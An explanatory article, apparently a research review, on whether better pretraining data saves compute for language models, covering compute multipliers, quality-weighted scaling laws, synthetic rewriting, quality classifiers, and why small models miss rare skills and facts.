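The September 2026 blog post that compared the Pile with OpenWebText reports a larger version of this experiment. It uses one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the model's design, its starting parameters, the method for adjusting them and every other choice except the data. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

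The team trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. It also used five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP to measure how scores rise with compute. The models are small, since at 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is only enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens.

For each budget, recipe and dataset, the team tried several model sizes and used the loss on unseen text from that dataset to find the best one, so it didn't have to compare losses across datasets. Every model used the same method of dividing text into tokens and could process 2,048 tokens at once. The team then compared the models by their average score on the ten OLMES tests.

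To turn scores into a compute multiplier, the team took the score of a reference model and found the smallest budget at which the new data or recipe matched it. Suppose the old data gives 40 per cent at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the new data gives 37 per cent at 10¹⁷·⁵ and 41 per cent at 10¹⁸. (These scores are invented.) On a straight line between the last two points, the new data reaches 40 per cent at 10¹⁷·⁸⁷⁵ FLOP, so

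multiplier = 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁷·⁸⁷⁵ ≈ 13.

If the reference score were 39 per cent instead, the multiplier would be 18, and at 41 per cent it would be 10, so a one-point error in a score can change the result a lot. The team trained at least three copies of each model on the compute curves to reduce this noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave one of 3.7. These equal gains of 51 and 24 per cent a year. The post describes this as 3.24 times more improvement from data, but dividing one multiplier by the other exaggerates the difference, because multipliers combine by multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

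### Do the two gains add up?

The team also fitted a simple equation to the 49 scores:

score = overall average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset.

It explains 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 per cent includes noise, since the team trained each combination in the grid only once, and any cases where a recipe worked unusually well with a particular dataset. The team concludes that the gains are mostly independent, so a developer can benefit from the newest data without using the newest recipe.

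That is true of the scores, but the compute savings overlap. If they were independent, using both the 2025 data and the 2025 recipe would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The team measured a joint gain of 57 per cent a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. A developer who already had the 2025 data would therefore save only a further factor of about 1.25 by adopting the 2025 recipe, while one who already had the recipe would save a further factor of about 4 by adopting the data. Data accounts for at least half of the joint gain in either case, but its share depends on which change comes first.

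The overlap may arise because the new combination matches the 2019 baseline at only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where some improvements in model design may not yet help. The team makes a similar point about its whole experiment, since many design advances stopped large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which matters little in a run with less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The team also suspects that better data helps large models less.

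The Pile's poor result may not hold at larger scales either. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, whereas a well-balanced run of 10²⁰ FLOP needs about 18 billion, so the team expects the much larger Pile to overtake it eventually. The experiment included no synthetic data or text commissioned from experts. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving such selections indefinitely.

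### Why other estimates give data a smaller share

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Li and colleagues, compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, well above the range of the grid. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own filtered dataset, DCLM, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. A large multiplier is therefore possible at these budgets too, but it depends on which datasets are compared.

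Gundlach and colleagues mainly set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began by removing design improvements from small models one at a time. Most of these improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9, so design improvements overlap, as those in the grid do.

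They attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. The other was Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training tokens. At 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that these changes contributed factors of 352 and 3.7 to a total gain of 3,360. The larger figure relies on a long extrapolation, because according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

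Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate for better data, a factor of at most 3, from other work rather than comparing datasets themselves. They considered it too uncertain to include in their total. That total is 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 they set out to explain, and they list better data as one possible reason for the gap.

Their results could be consistent with the grid's, even though data mattered more than design in the grid. The grid leaves out both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important, because its oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer and the team behind the grid chose a suitable balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe. Model design could therefore have contributed more since 2012 even if data has contributed more since 2019.

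Most estimates of software progress, the combined gain from algorithms and data, come from finished models instead of experiments. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One method is to find later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but few models are suitable. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

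Other estimates use statistical models, which need assumptions of their own. One model assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

Epoch AI's own guess is that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their design. Epoch AI thinks that better data and the growing benefits of Transformers at scale both contributed, but doubts that either explains the whole gain. The grid's estimate of 1.57 times a year is much lower, partly because the grid leaves out large runs, synthetic data and post-training.

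### How much does noise cost?

A scaling law predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. *Scaling Laws Revisited* adds its quality measure, Q:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E.

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters, except Q, are constants that researchers fit to their results. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks with more or better text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become.

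To fit this equation, the researchers trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. They damaged up to half the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Q is the share of documents they left undamaged, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. They found β to be about 0.396 and γ about 0.401.

Rewriting the denominator of the second term as (D × Q^(γ/β))^β shows how much clean text a damaged dataset is worth:

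equivalent clean tokens = D × Q^(γ/β) ≈ D × Q¹·⁰¹.

With half of the documents damaged, 10 billion tokens were worth about 5 billion clean ones. The damaged documents contributed almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact. The paper compares this result with theories that predict equivalent tokens, so the relevant figure is γ/β, which is about 1. The paper instead uses γ, which is well below 1, to conclude that the models were robust to moderate damage. That conclusion fits its translation experiment better, where γ/β is about 0.7.

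Removing the damaged half would halve the compute without affecting the loss, a multiplier of about 2. Getting a multiplier of 12 this way would require a dataset in which only about one document in twelve was clean. OpenWebText is far cleaner than that because it consists of pages that Reddit users recommended, so most of the gain in the grid must come from choosing more useful text rather than from removing gibberish.

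The equation also assumes that noisy and clean data eventually lead to the same loss, because the second term approaches zero as D grows, whatever the value of Q. This assumption rules out the strong claim that no amount of compute on the old data would be enough. The experiments can't test that claim, since they used one model size for each task and at most 10 billion tokens.

### Rewriting the web

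The grid didn't include synthetic data, but Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested it under similar conditions in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They used a small language model to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials or question-and-answer lists. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half from rewritten pages and half from original ones. Each run used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The scores below are averages over 12 tests.

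| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-rated web pages from FineWeb | 8.83 |
| High-rated web pages from FineWeb | 11.82 |
| High-rated pages and rewritten low-rated pages | 12.99 |
| UltraFineWeb | 13.00 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| High-rated pages and mathematics problems | 15.31 |
| High-rated pages and tables from FinePhrase | 17.18 |

Niklaus and colleagues built the FinePhrase dataset using their best methods. Rewriting also made low-rated pages useful. Replacing half of the high-rated text with rewritten low-rated pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

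The study reports scores instead of compute multipliers, but one comparison gives a rough estimate of the compute saved. Training on mathematics problems raised the score by 1.54 points over DCLM. Increasing the model from 1.2 to 6.2 billion parameters, with the same number of tokens, added another 1.54 points and took about five times the compute. For this mixture, better text therefore raised the score about as much as making the model five times larger, although increasing only the number of parameters is not the most efficient way to use compute.

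The rewriting took much less compute than each training run. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write 10.5 billion tokens, about a seventh of the compute used in each run, and a similar amount to read the original pages. Using a larger model for the rewriting didn't help. With mathematics problems written by a 27-billion-parameter model, the score was 14.76, slightly below the 15.31 achieved with the smaller model. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on copying knowledge from a much stronger model, unlike the gain from distillation.

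Part of the improvement probably comes from practice with the form of the tests. The instructions for making a table also asked for a question about it and an answer. Training on these tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, by 18.72 points. Because SQuAD v2 is one of 12 tests, this gain added about 1.6 points to the average, close to half of FinePhrase's lead over DCLM. On HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible continuation of a text, the score fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general quality with similarity to a benchmark's format.

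Training only on rewritten text was usually worse than mixing it with ordinary web pages. For text rewritten as tutorials, the score was 12.32 without the original pages and 14.30 with them. Scores fell most on tests of everyday language, so ordinary web text evidently contains something useful that is lost in rewriting.

### What do quality ratings measure?

Text that looks worse to a person can produce a better model. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, to write mathematics problems. Qwen3 always included a separate problem and solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 per cent of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Qwen3 began 115 of the outputs they checked with identical text, while SmolLM2 used its most common opening only three times.

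An older study, *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024), compared human ratings directly with training results. Two linguists for each of 11 European languages judged samples from four web datasets. Across the seven languages that all four datasets covered, they accepted 84 per cent of paragraphs as proper running text in both MaCoCu and OSCAR, 79 per cent in CC100 and 64 per cent in mC4. The researchers then trained models for five of the languages, and CC100 gave the best results overall. OSCAR came last, probably because it was the smallest. After a shorter run, in which the amount of available text mattered less, CC100 was still ahead and the other three were close together.

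Quality may still matter despite these results. The linguists judged whether the text was fluent, not whether it was informative. Van Noord and colleagues also started from XLM-R, a model originally trained on CC100, and this may have favoured that dataset. XLM-R analyses text rather than writing it, and bad prose in the training data might affect a model that writes more strongly.

At the scale of pretraining, developers use classifiers instead of human raters. For FineWeb-Edu, a large filtered dataset, developers had a Llama 3 model rate documents from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this classifier and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages, before and after a language model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information.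 The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the pages scored 2 or less before the rewrite and passed the usual threshold of 3 after it.

The ratings that the classifier learned to predict may be partly at fault. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked these documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages. They also didn't train a model on the pages that passed the filter. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the high-rated text with Wikipedia-style versions, the score rose from 11.82 to 13.14. A classifier that prefers this style may therefore be responding to something that helps.

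Other classifiers learn to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that such a classifier doesn't simply look for pages that resemble the good documents. An ideal one gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) ÷ (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding the page in each collection. A page that is typical of both collections gets a middling score. A page that is less common among the good documents can score higher if it is even rarer on the web.

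Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective parts of a web dataset. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but beyond a certain point the models usually became worse at predicting the good documents, and some became worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter helped mainly by rejecting typical web pages, including the worst ones. For some collections of good documents, training on the filtered web pages gave better results than training on the good documents themselves.

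Using ARC-Easy itself as the collection of good documents produced the best ARC-Easy scores. This looks like a mild form of training on the test task, and DCLM may have benefited in a similar way. DCLM trained its classifier on Reddit explanations and instruction-response pairs, both of which resemble benchmark questions more than most web pages do.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. If a filter selects cleaner text, a model trained on that text should do better even at predicting messier text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. They observed this when they made mixtures of clean and dirty documents, but not when they selected text by the classifier's scores. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect style and subject. Filtering too strictly by these scores can remove useful material. The 2023 survey *Data Management For Training Large Language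 Models* cites a 2021 experiment in which aggressive filtering lowered performance on many tasks.

### Cheaper abilities or new ones?

These experiments support the weak claim, that better data lets a model reach an ability with less compute. They couldn't have supported the strong claim, because a multiplier of 12 means that a model trained on the old data reached the same score with 12 times the compute.

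The middle claim needs evidence about particular abilities that a larger run missed. The grid's average score over ten tests can't provide that evidence, because small improvements on every test can raise the average without the model learning to do anything new.

Even the weak claim is less secure for abilities than for benchmark scores. The models in the grid didn't receive the kind of brief practice that removed newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. Giving every model in the grid the same practice and then testing it on fresh questions would show how much of the factor of 12 remains.

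## Why does a model miss an ability that its training data contained?

A compute multiplier shows how much compute one dataset saves over another, but not why. Knowing why would help settle whether more compute on the old text would have produced a missing ability (the middle claim) or never would have (the strong claim).

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that the tasks in a training set compete for space in the model, so a small model learns the common and simple tasks, while a larger one also has room for the rest. Other researchers have found that junk text can slow the learning of facts, and that a model may store a fact in a form it can't use.

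### When more text cannot help

Huang and colleagues start from a scaling law like the one above, without the term for quality:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

More text (a larger D) shrinks only the second term, so the first term stays high for a small model (a small N) no matter how long it trains.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how small is too small. When a developer balances parameters and tokens for a fixed amount of compute, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Huang and colleagues quote exponents of about 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, which makes the second term about 0.9 times the first. A smaller model with unlimited text would have no second term, so it could match the larger model if its first term were at most 1.9 times as big. For that, it needs at least

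1.9^(−1/0.46) ≈ 0.25

of the larger model's parameters. By this formula, a model with less than a quarter of the parameters would never catch up.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited text. It also describes average loss, so it doesn't show which abilities the smaller model lacks. To find out, they built an artificial case with tasks they could control.

### Common tasks take up the space

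Researchers trained small networks on a mixture of up to 32 tasks. In each task, the network must calculate some target numbers from a list of input numbers. It first compresses the input into a shorter list, which all the tasks share. The length of this shorter list is the network's width. Each task is simple enough for a small network to learn when trained on that task alone, much as a small language model can learn a task it missed if it is fine-tuned on it.

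A feature is a pattern in the input that helps with a task, and each unit of width can hold one. Its weight, λ, is the amount of error on the task that it removes. Its utility also depends on how common the task is:

u = π × λ,

where π is the task's share of the training data (not the number 3.14). Huang and colleagues prove that a network of a given width has the lowest total error when it keeps the features with the highest utility, regardless of which tasks they belong to.

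Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. The features of each task have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Feature | Weight | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

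A network of width 3 learns three features of the common task and nothing about the rare one. At width 4 it adds the common task's fourth feature, because the gain from that feature (0.059) is larger than the gain from the rare task's first feature (0.050). It learns the rare task's first feature only at width 5, which removes 61 per cent of the error on that task.

Changing the data can have the same effect at width 3. The rare task's first feature has a utility of π and the common task's third has a utility of (1 − π)/9, so the rare task's feature is more useful when π is above 10 per cent. Deleting slightly more than half of the common text would raise the rare task's share above that level without adding any examples of it. The network would then lose the common task's third feature, and the remaining error on that task would rise from 17 to 24 per cent.

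This example fits the middle claim. The network of width 3 fails on the old data and succeeds on the new, but a wider network would have succeeded on the old data too. The strong claim fails here because a wide enough network will learn at least one feature for any task that appears in the data. The width needed can be large, though. If the rare task made up only 0.01 per cent of the data, the network would need a width of 100 to learn its first feature.

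When Huang and colleagues trained real networks of different widths, the errors closely matched these predictions. Extending the training from 100,000 to 1 million steps didn't help the narrow networks with the tasks they had missed. When the tasks differed in complexity, the order of learning depended on complexity as well as frequency, so a network could learn a rare, simple task before a more common one whose weight was spread over many features.

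The theory assumes that the tasks share no features. In real text, a rare kind of arithmetic problem may depend on the same knowledge of numbers as common ones, so a language model could learn it more easily than you would expect from its frequency.

### How a model forgets between examples

The ranking by utility describes the end of training, but it doesn't explain how a model learns anything from a task it rarely sees, or why a small model fails to learn the skill gradually.

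In the simplest case, a network of width 1 has to serve two tasks, and each training example turns it towards its own task. Let θ be a small angle that measures how far the network has turned from the common task towards the rare one. After one rare example and then G common ones,

θ after the gap ≈ θ before the gap × e^(−2ηG),

where η is the size of each training step. With a step size of 0.01 and a gap of 100 examples, only about 14 per cent of the progress remains. The next rare example has to start almost from the beginning.

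A wider network forgets less because common tasks change the parameters only while the network still makes errors on them. Once it has learned most of what those tasks require, they change the parameters little, and the rare task can use the remaining width. The network keeps the rare feature if that feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep. In the example above, the rare feature has a utility of 0.050. The network loses it at width 4, where the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.059, but keeps it at width 5, where the weakest has a utility of 0.038.

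Huang and colleagues repeatedly withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps, then presented many examples of it in a single batch. They kept the task's overall share of the data the same however long the gap was. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve over time.

Two datasets with the same contents can teach a small model different things if the order differs. Quality measures that score documents one at a time can't detect the effect of order.

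### Hidden numbers in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then tested the theory on language models of five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the design and training set-up of the OLMo series. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection, in about 50,000 batches.

Examples of a natural task are hard to count because they can be worded in many ways. Huang and colleagues therefore added two artificial tasks that were unlikely to occur in the text already. They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first token's number is smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that it is. In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum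 is 100 or more.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models were trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so they had to infer the hidden order or the rule for addition, not just memorize pairs.

Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which Huang and colleagues describe as roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run contains only about 5,000 examples. To check that these frequencies were realistic, they also estimated how often two similar tasks, such as completing a simple sum, occur naturally in Dolma.

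Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and scored better on unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones, and only at the higher frequencies. In models that had learned comparison, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activity that represented the hidden order. When they altered the activity along this direction, the answers changed as expected 96 per cent of the time, so these models had learned the order itself.

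For the comparison task, the effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared in the training data. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, loss on the task fell with loss on ordinary text in roughly the same way for models of every size, but both fell faster in larger models. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models kept up at first and then stopped improving on the task, one after another. Larger models did better even with the same compute.

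A shortage of text doesn't explain why the smaller models stalled. The model labelled 20M has about 29 million parameters, so a full run trains it on over 7,000 tokens per parameter. Making the examples ten times more frequent helped it keep up with the larger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

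The order of examples mattered here too. The total number of comparison examples stayed the same, but they were spread differently: one every batch, ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Small gaps between groups of examples made almost no difference, but large gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task.

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference directly. For each batch, they calculated how training on it would change a set of neurons important for comparison, and measured how closely that change matched the one that would improve comparison. A similarity of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. When a batch contained comparison examples, the similarity was 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter one.

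They then repeated the measurement using only the ordinary text. The similarity was close to zero for the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and averaged 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. The better evidence for interference is how much the similarity varies from batch to batch, because this variation can outweigh the effect of the few task examples. The positive average doesn't by itself show that ordinary text erased the skill, since changes in that direction would help with the task.

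The scores and the spacing experiment support the theory more than these measurements do, which cover one task and three models. Huang and colleagues didn't test very large models, models trained on far more text than usual, or extreme frequencies. They tested complexity only in the artificial networks. They think their theory is compatible with two other explanations, that larger models can represent more and that larger models learn more from each example.

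For these two tasks, the results favour the middle claim over the strong one. The smaller models missed skills in their training text, and larger models learned them from the same text. The smaller models also did better when examples of the skills were more frequent.

### Sudden jumps when the mixture changes

In the OLMo experiments, higher frequency gradually improved performance on some tasks. In other cases, a small change in the data mixture determines whether a model learns almost nothing or most of the material.

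In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, the filtered web dataset described earlier. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, with the wording and order changed at every appearance. They trained models from the open Pythia series, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and asked them to complete sentences about details such as where a person was born.

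Researchers trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up between 10 and 25 per cent of the tokens, and began to rise steadily only above 30 per cent. For models with 410 million parameters and biographies of four times as many people, accuracy stayed near zero when the share of biographies was 30 per cent or less, but reached 80 per cent when the share was 40 per cent.

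Increasing model size produced similar jumps. With the data mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the result doesn't depend on counting only exact answers.

Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long on a mixture with 20 per cent biographies, but its accuracy was still near zero even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. As they reduced the share of biographies, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy eventually grew at least exponentially.

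Their explanation is again a competition for space. A model can store a limited amount of information, and it reduces its total loss most by storing whatever is worth the most per unit of space. Suppose the lowest possible loss on web text is C + A/M^α, where M is the amount of space and the other letters are constants. One more unit of space then reduces this loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Storing a fact is worthwhile only if its frequency, f, is higher than this, so

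lowest frequency a model learns ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

Accuracy jumps because all the biographies are equally common and equally useful, so they become worth storing at about the same point. Huang and colleagues trained their artificial networks on tasks whose features differed in usefulness, so those networks learned the features one at a time.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others. The lowest frequency at which a model could learn a biography fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 series showed a similar trend for real facts, using Wikipedia page views to estimate frequency. But the rate differed between series, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact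 appears in training text.

The jumps also occur for a simple calculation. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They drew new coordinates for each example, so there were many possible questions. Accuracy on new questions jumped as they increased model size or the share of mathematical text. Other mathematical skills could behave differently, since this one needs only a short formula and whole numbers below 100.

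These results suggest two easy ways to improve the data. The first is to discard some of it. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models with biographies of 1.28 million people and got accuracy near zero. When they kept the biographies of only half the people, accuracy across all 1.28 million rose to 37 per cent, because the model learned about three-quarters of those who remained. When they kept 62.5 per cent, each person again appeared too rarely, and accuracy was near zero.

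The second way is to restate facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues added short entries, with just a name, a birth date and an occupation, to a set of real Wikipedia biographies. When these entries amounted to 10 per cent of the biographies' tokens, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30 per cent it learned 20 times as many. The biographies' share of the training mixture stayed the same, so the gain came from fitting more facts into the same number of tokens.

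A larger model can learn facts from a data mixture that a smaller model doesn't learn from it even with 16 times as much training. A developer who sees no progress from longer training on the old data therefore can't conclude that the strong claim is true. To test the middle claim, the further run on the old data has to use its extra compute for more parameters as well as more tokens.

Even so, the model may have to be impractically large. If the measured exponent held at every scale, learning a fact 1,000 times too rare for one model would take a model about 400 times larger. Training that model on proportionally more tokens would take roughly 160,000 times the compute. If the first model was already large, no laboratory could supply that much compute, so better data would be the only realistic way to learn the fact.

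Real datasets contain many kinds of facts at many frequencies, so Gu and colleagues expect the overall scores of models trained on them to rise more smoothly. A model could still go suddenly from lacking an individual fact or procedure to having it. Gu and colleagues also warn that tests on small models may reveal little about how useful a dataset is for large ones. In the grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, for example, some datasets may contain material too rare for any of the small models to learn.

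### Some kinds of junk do more harm than others

Junk text makes useful text rarer, and can also slow learning even when the number of useful examples stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.3, by counting the bits of information that models stored. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

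Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to reproduce the facts as accurately as the models did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, but only about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

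Next, they filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each so rare that the models could learn almost nothing about them. They made training eight times longer so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. This junk looked like useful text, and it did much more damage than the random tokens in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, which had simply failed to help.

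Repetitive junk caused no such loss. When the junk biographies covered only 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without junk. Once a model has learned a fact, further copies waste compute but leave the model little to correct.

More training made up for most of the damage from the unfamiliar biographies. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in the run without junk, where each fact appeared 100 times. The run with junk was 80 times longer, so clean data had a compute multiplier of more than 80 for a model of that size. The experiment strongly supports the weak claim but doesn't support the strong one. A larger model might have needed less extra compute to learn the facts from the noisy mixture, because large models may tolerate junk better.

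This recovery seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that longer training barely helped. The background text may explain the difference. A model can't learn much from biographies that almost never repeat, so the junk biographies left its capacity free for useful facts. Real web text contains patterns worth learning, and a small model may use all its capacity on them.

Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the loss without removing the junk, by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography. With the token, the loss at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 appearances, the models did as well as models trained without junk for 100 appearances. The models learned on their own that the text after the token was worth remembering, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that website names could serve the same purpose.

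Later work tried this with real web pages. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's name before each page for the first 90 per cent of training. The last 10 per cent leaves the names out, so that the finished model doesn't depend on them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up training, but broad ones made no noticeable difference. Combining web addresses with detailed quality scores sped up early learning, but the final results were about the same as without labels.

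In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels also made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. So the large gain with invented biographies is a poor guide to what labels can do for ordinary pretraining.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model can also store a fact but fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning thus covered the question format but not the answers to the test questions.

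With one biography per person, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the new questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each stating the same facts in different words and a different order, they answered 96.6 per cent correctly. When the five versions differed only in wording, the figure was 41 per cent. When they differed only in sentence order, it was 70 per cent.

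To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. When the training data had only one version of each person's biography, the classifier identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those sentences.

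When the training data contained five shuffled and reworded versions of each biography, the classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the person's name appeared. The models' correct answers support the same explanation. In the single biographies, the birth date always came straight after the name, and it was the only fact that the models retrieved fairly often, about 33 per cent of the time.

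Increasing compute didn't solve the problem. A model with 682 million parameters, or nearly 7,000 for each person, failed even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from later work with models of 1 billion parameters and data on 20 million people.

Of these experiments, this one best supports the strong claim. Longer training and a larger model both failed, while rewriting the same facts succeeded. The classifier also provides an independent explanation for the failures, which a flat line alone does not. A model can predict a fixed sequence of sentences perfectly without linking each fact to the person's name, so further training on that sequence would change it little. The experiment can't rule out that a vastly larger model would do better.

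The case is also extreme. Most well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adding varied biographies for some people also made the facts about others easier to retrieve, even though the text about the others stayed the same. A model trained on a mixed web crawl may therefore learn from common examples how to store facts usefully, and apply this to rare ones. The strong claim is most plausible for specialized collections that always present their facts in the same form.

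Including questions and answers from the start of training had a similar benefit. When the models saw questions about half of the people during pretraining, they correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even when the training data had only one biography of each person. Fine-tuning on the same kind of questions after pretraining did not have the same effect. The benefit of early questions may partly explain why rewriting web pages as question-and-answer lists can improve a model. It also means that a gain from such text doesn't always come only from practice with the form of a test.

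The model that rewrites the text doesn't need to have learned the facts in it, because it only has to restate them. This may be why Niklaus and colleagues gained nothing from using a larger model to do the rewriting.

A more recent paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia instead of facts about invented people. It distinguished the facts the models had stored from those they could recall. The strongest models had stored more than 95 per cent of the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. Recall failed mostly on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual order, such as asking for a person's name when the text normally starts with it.

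Letting a model reason before it answered helped it recall some of these facts. The middle and strong claims don't apply to those facts, because the older model had already stored them. A later model trained on more varied text may simply recall them more easily.

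## Can more compute make up for noisy or missing data?

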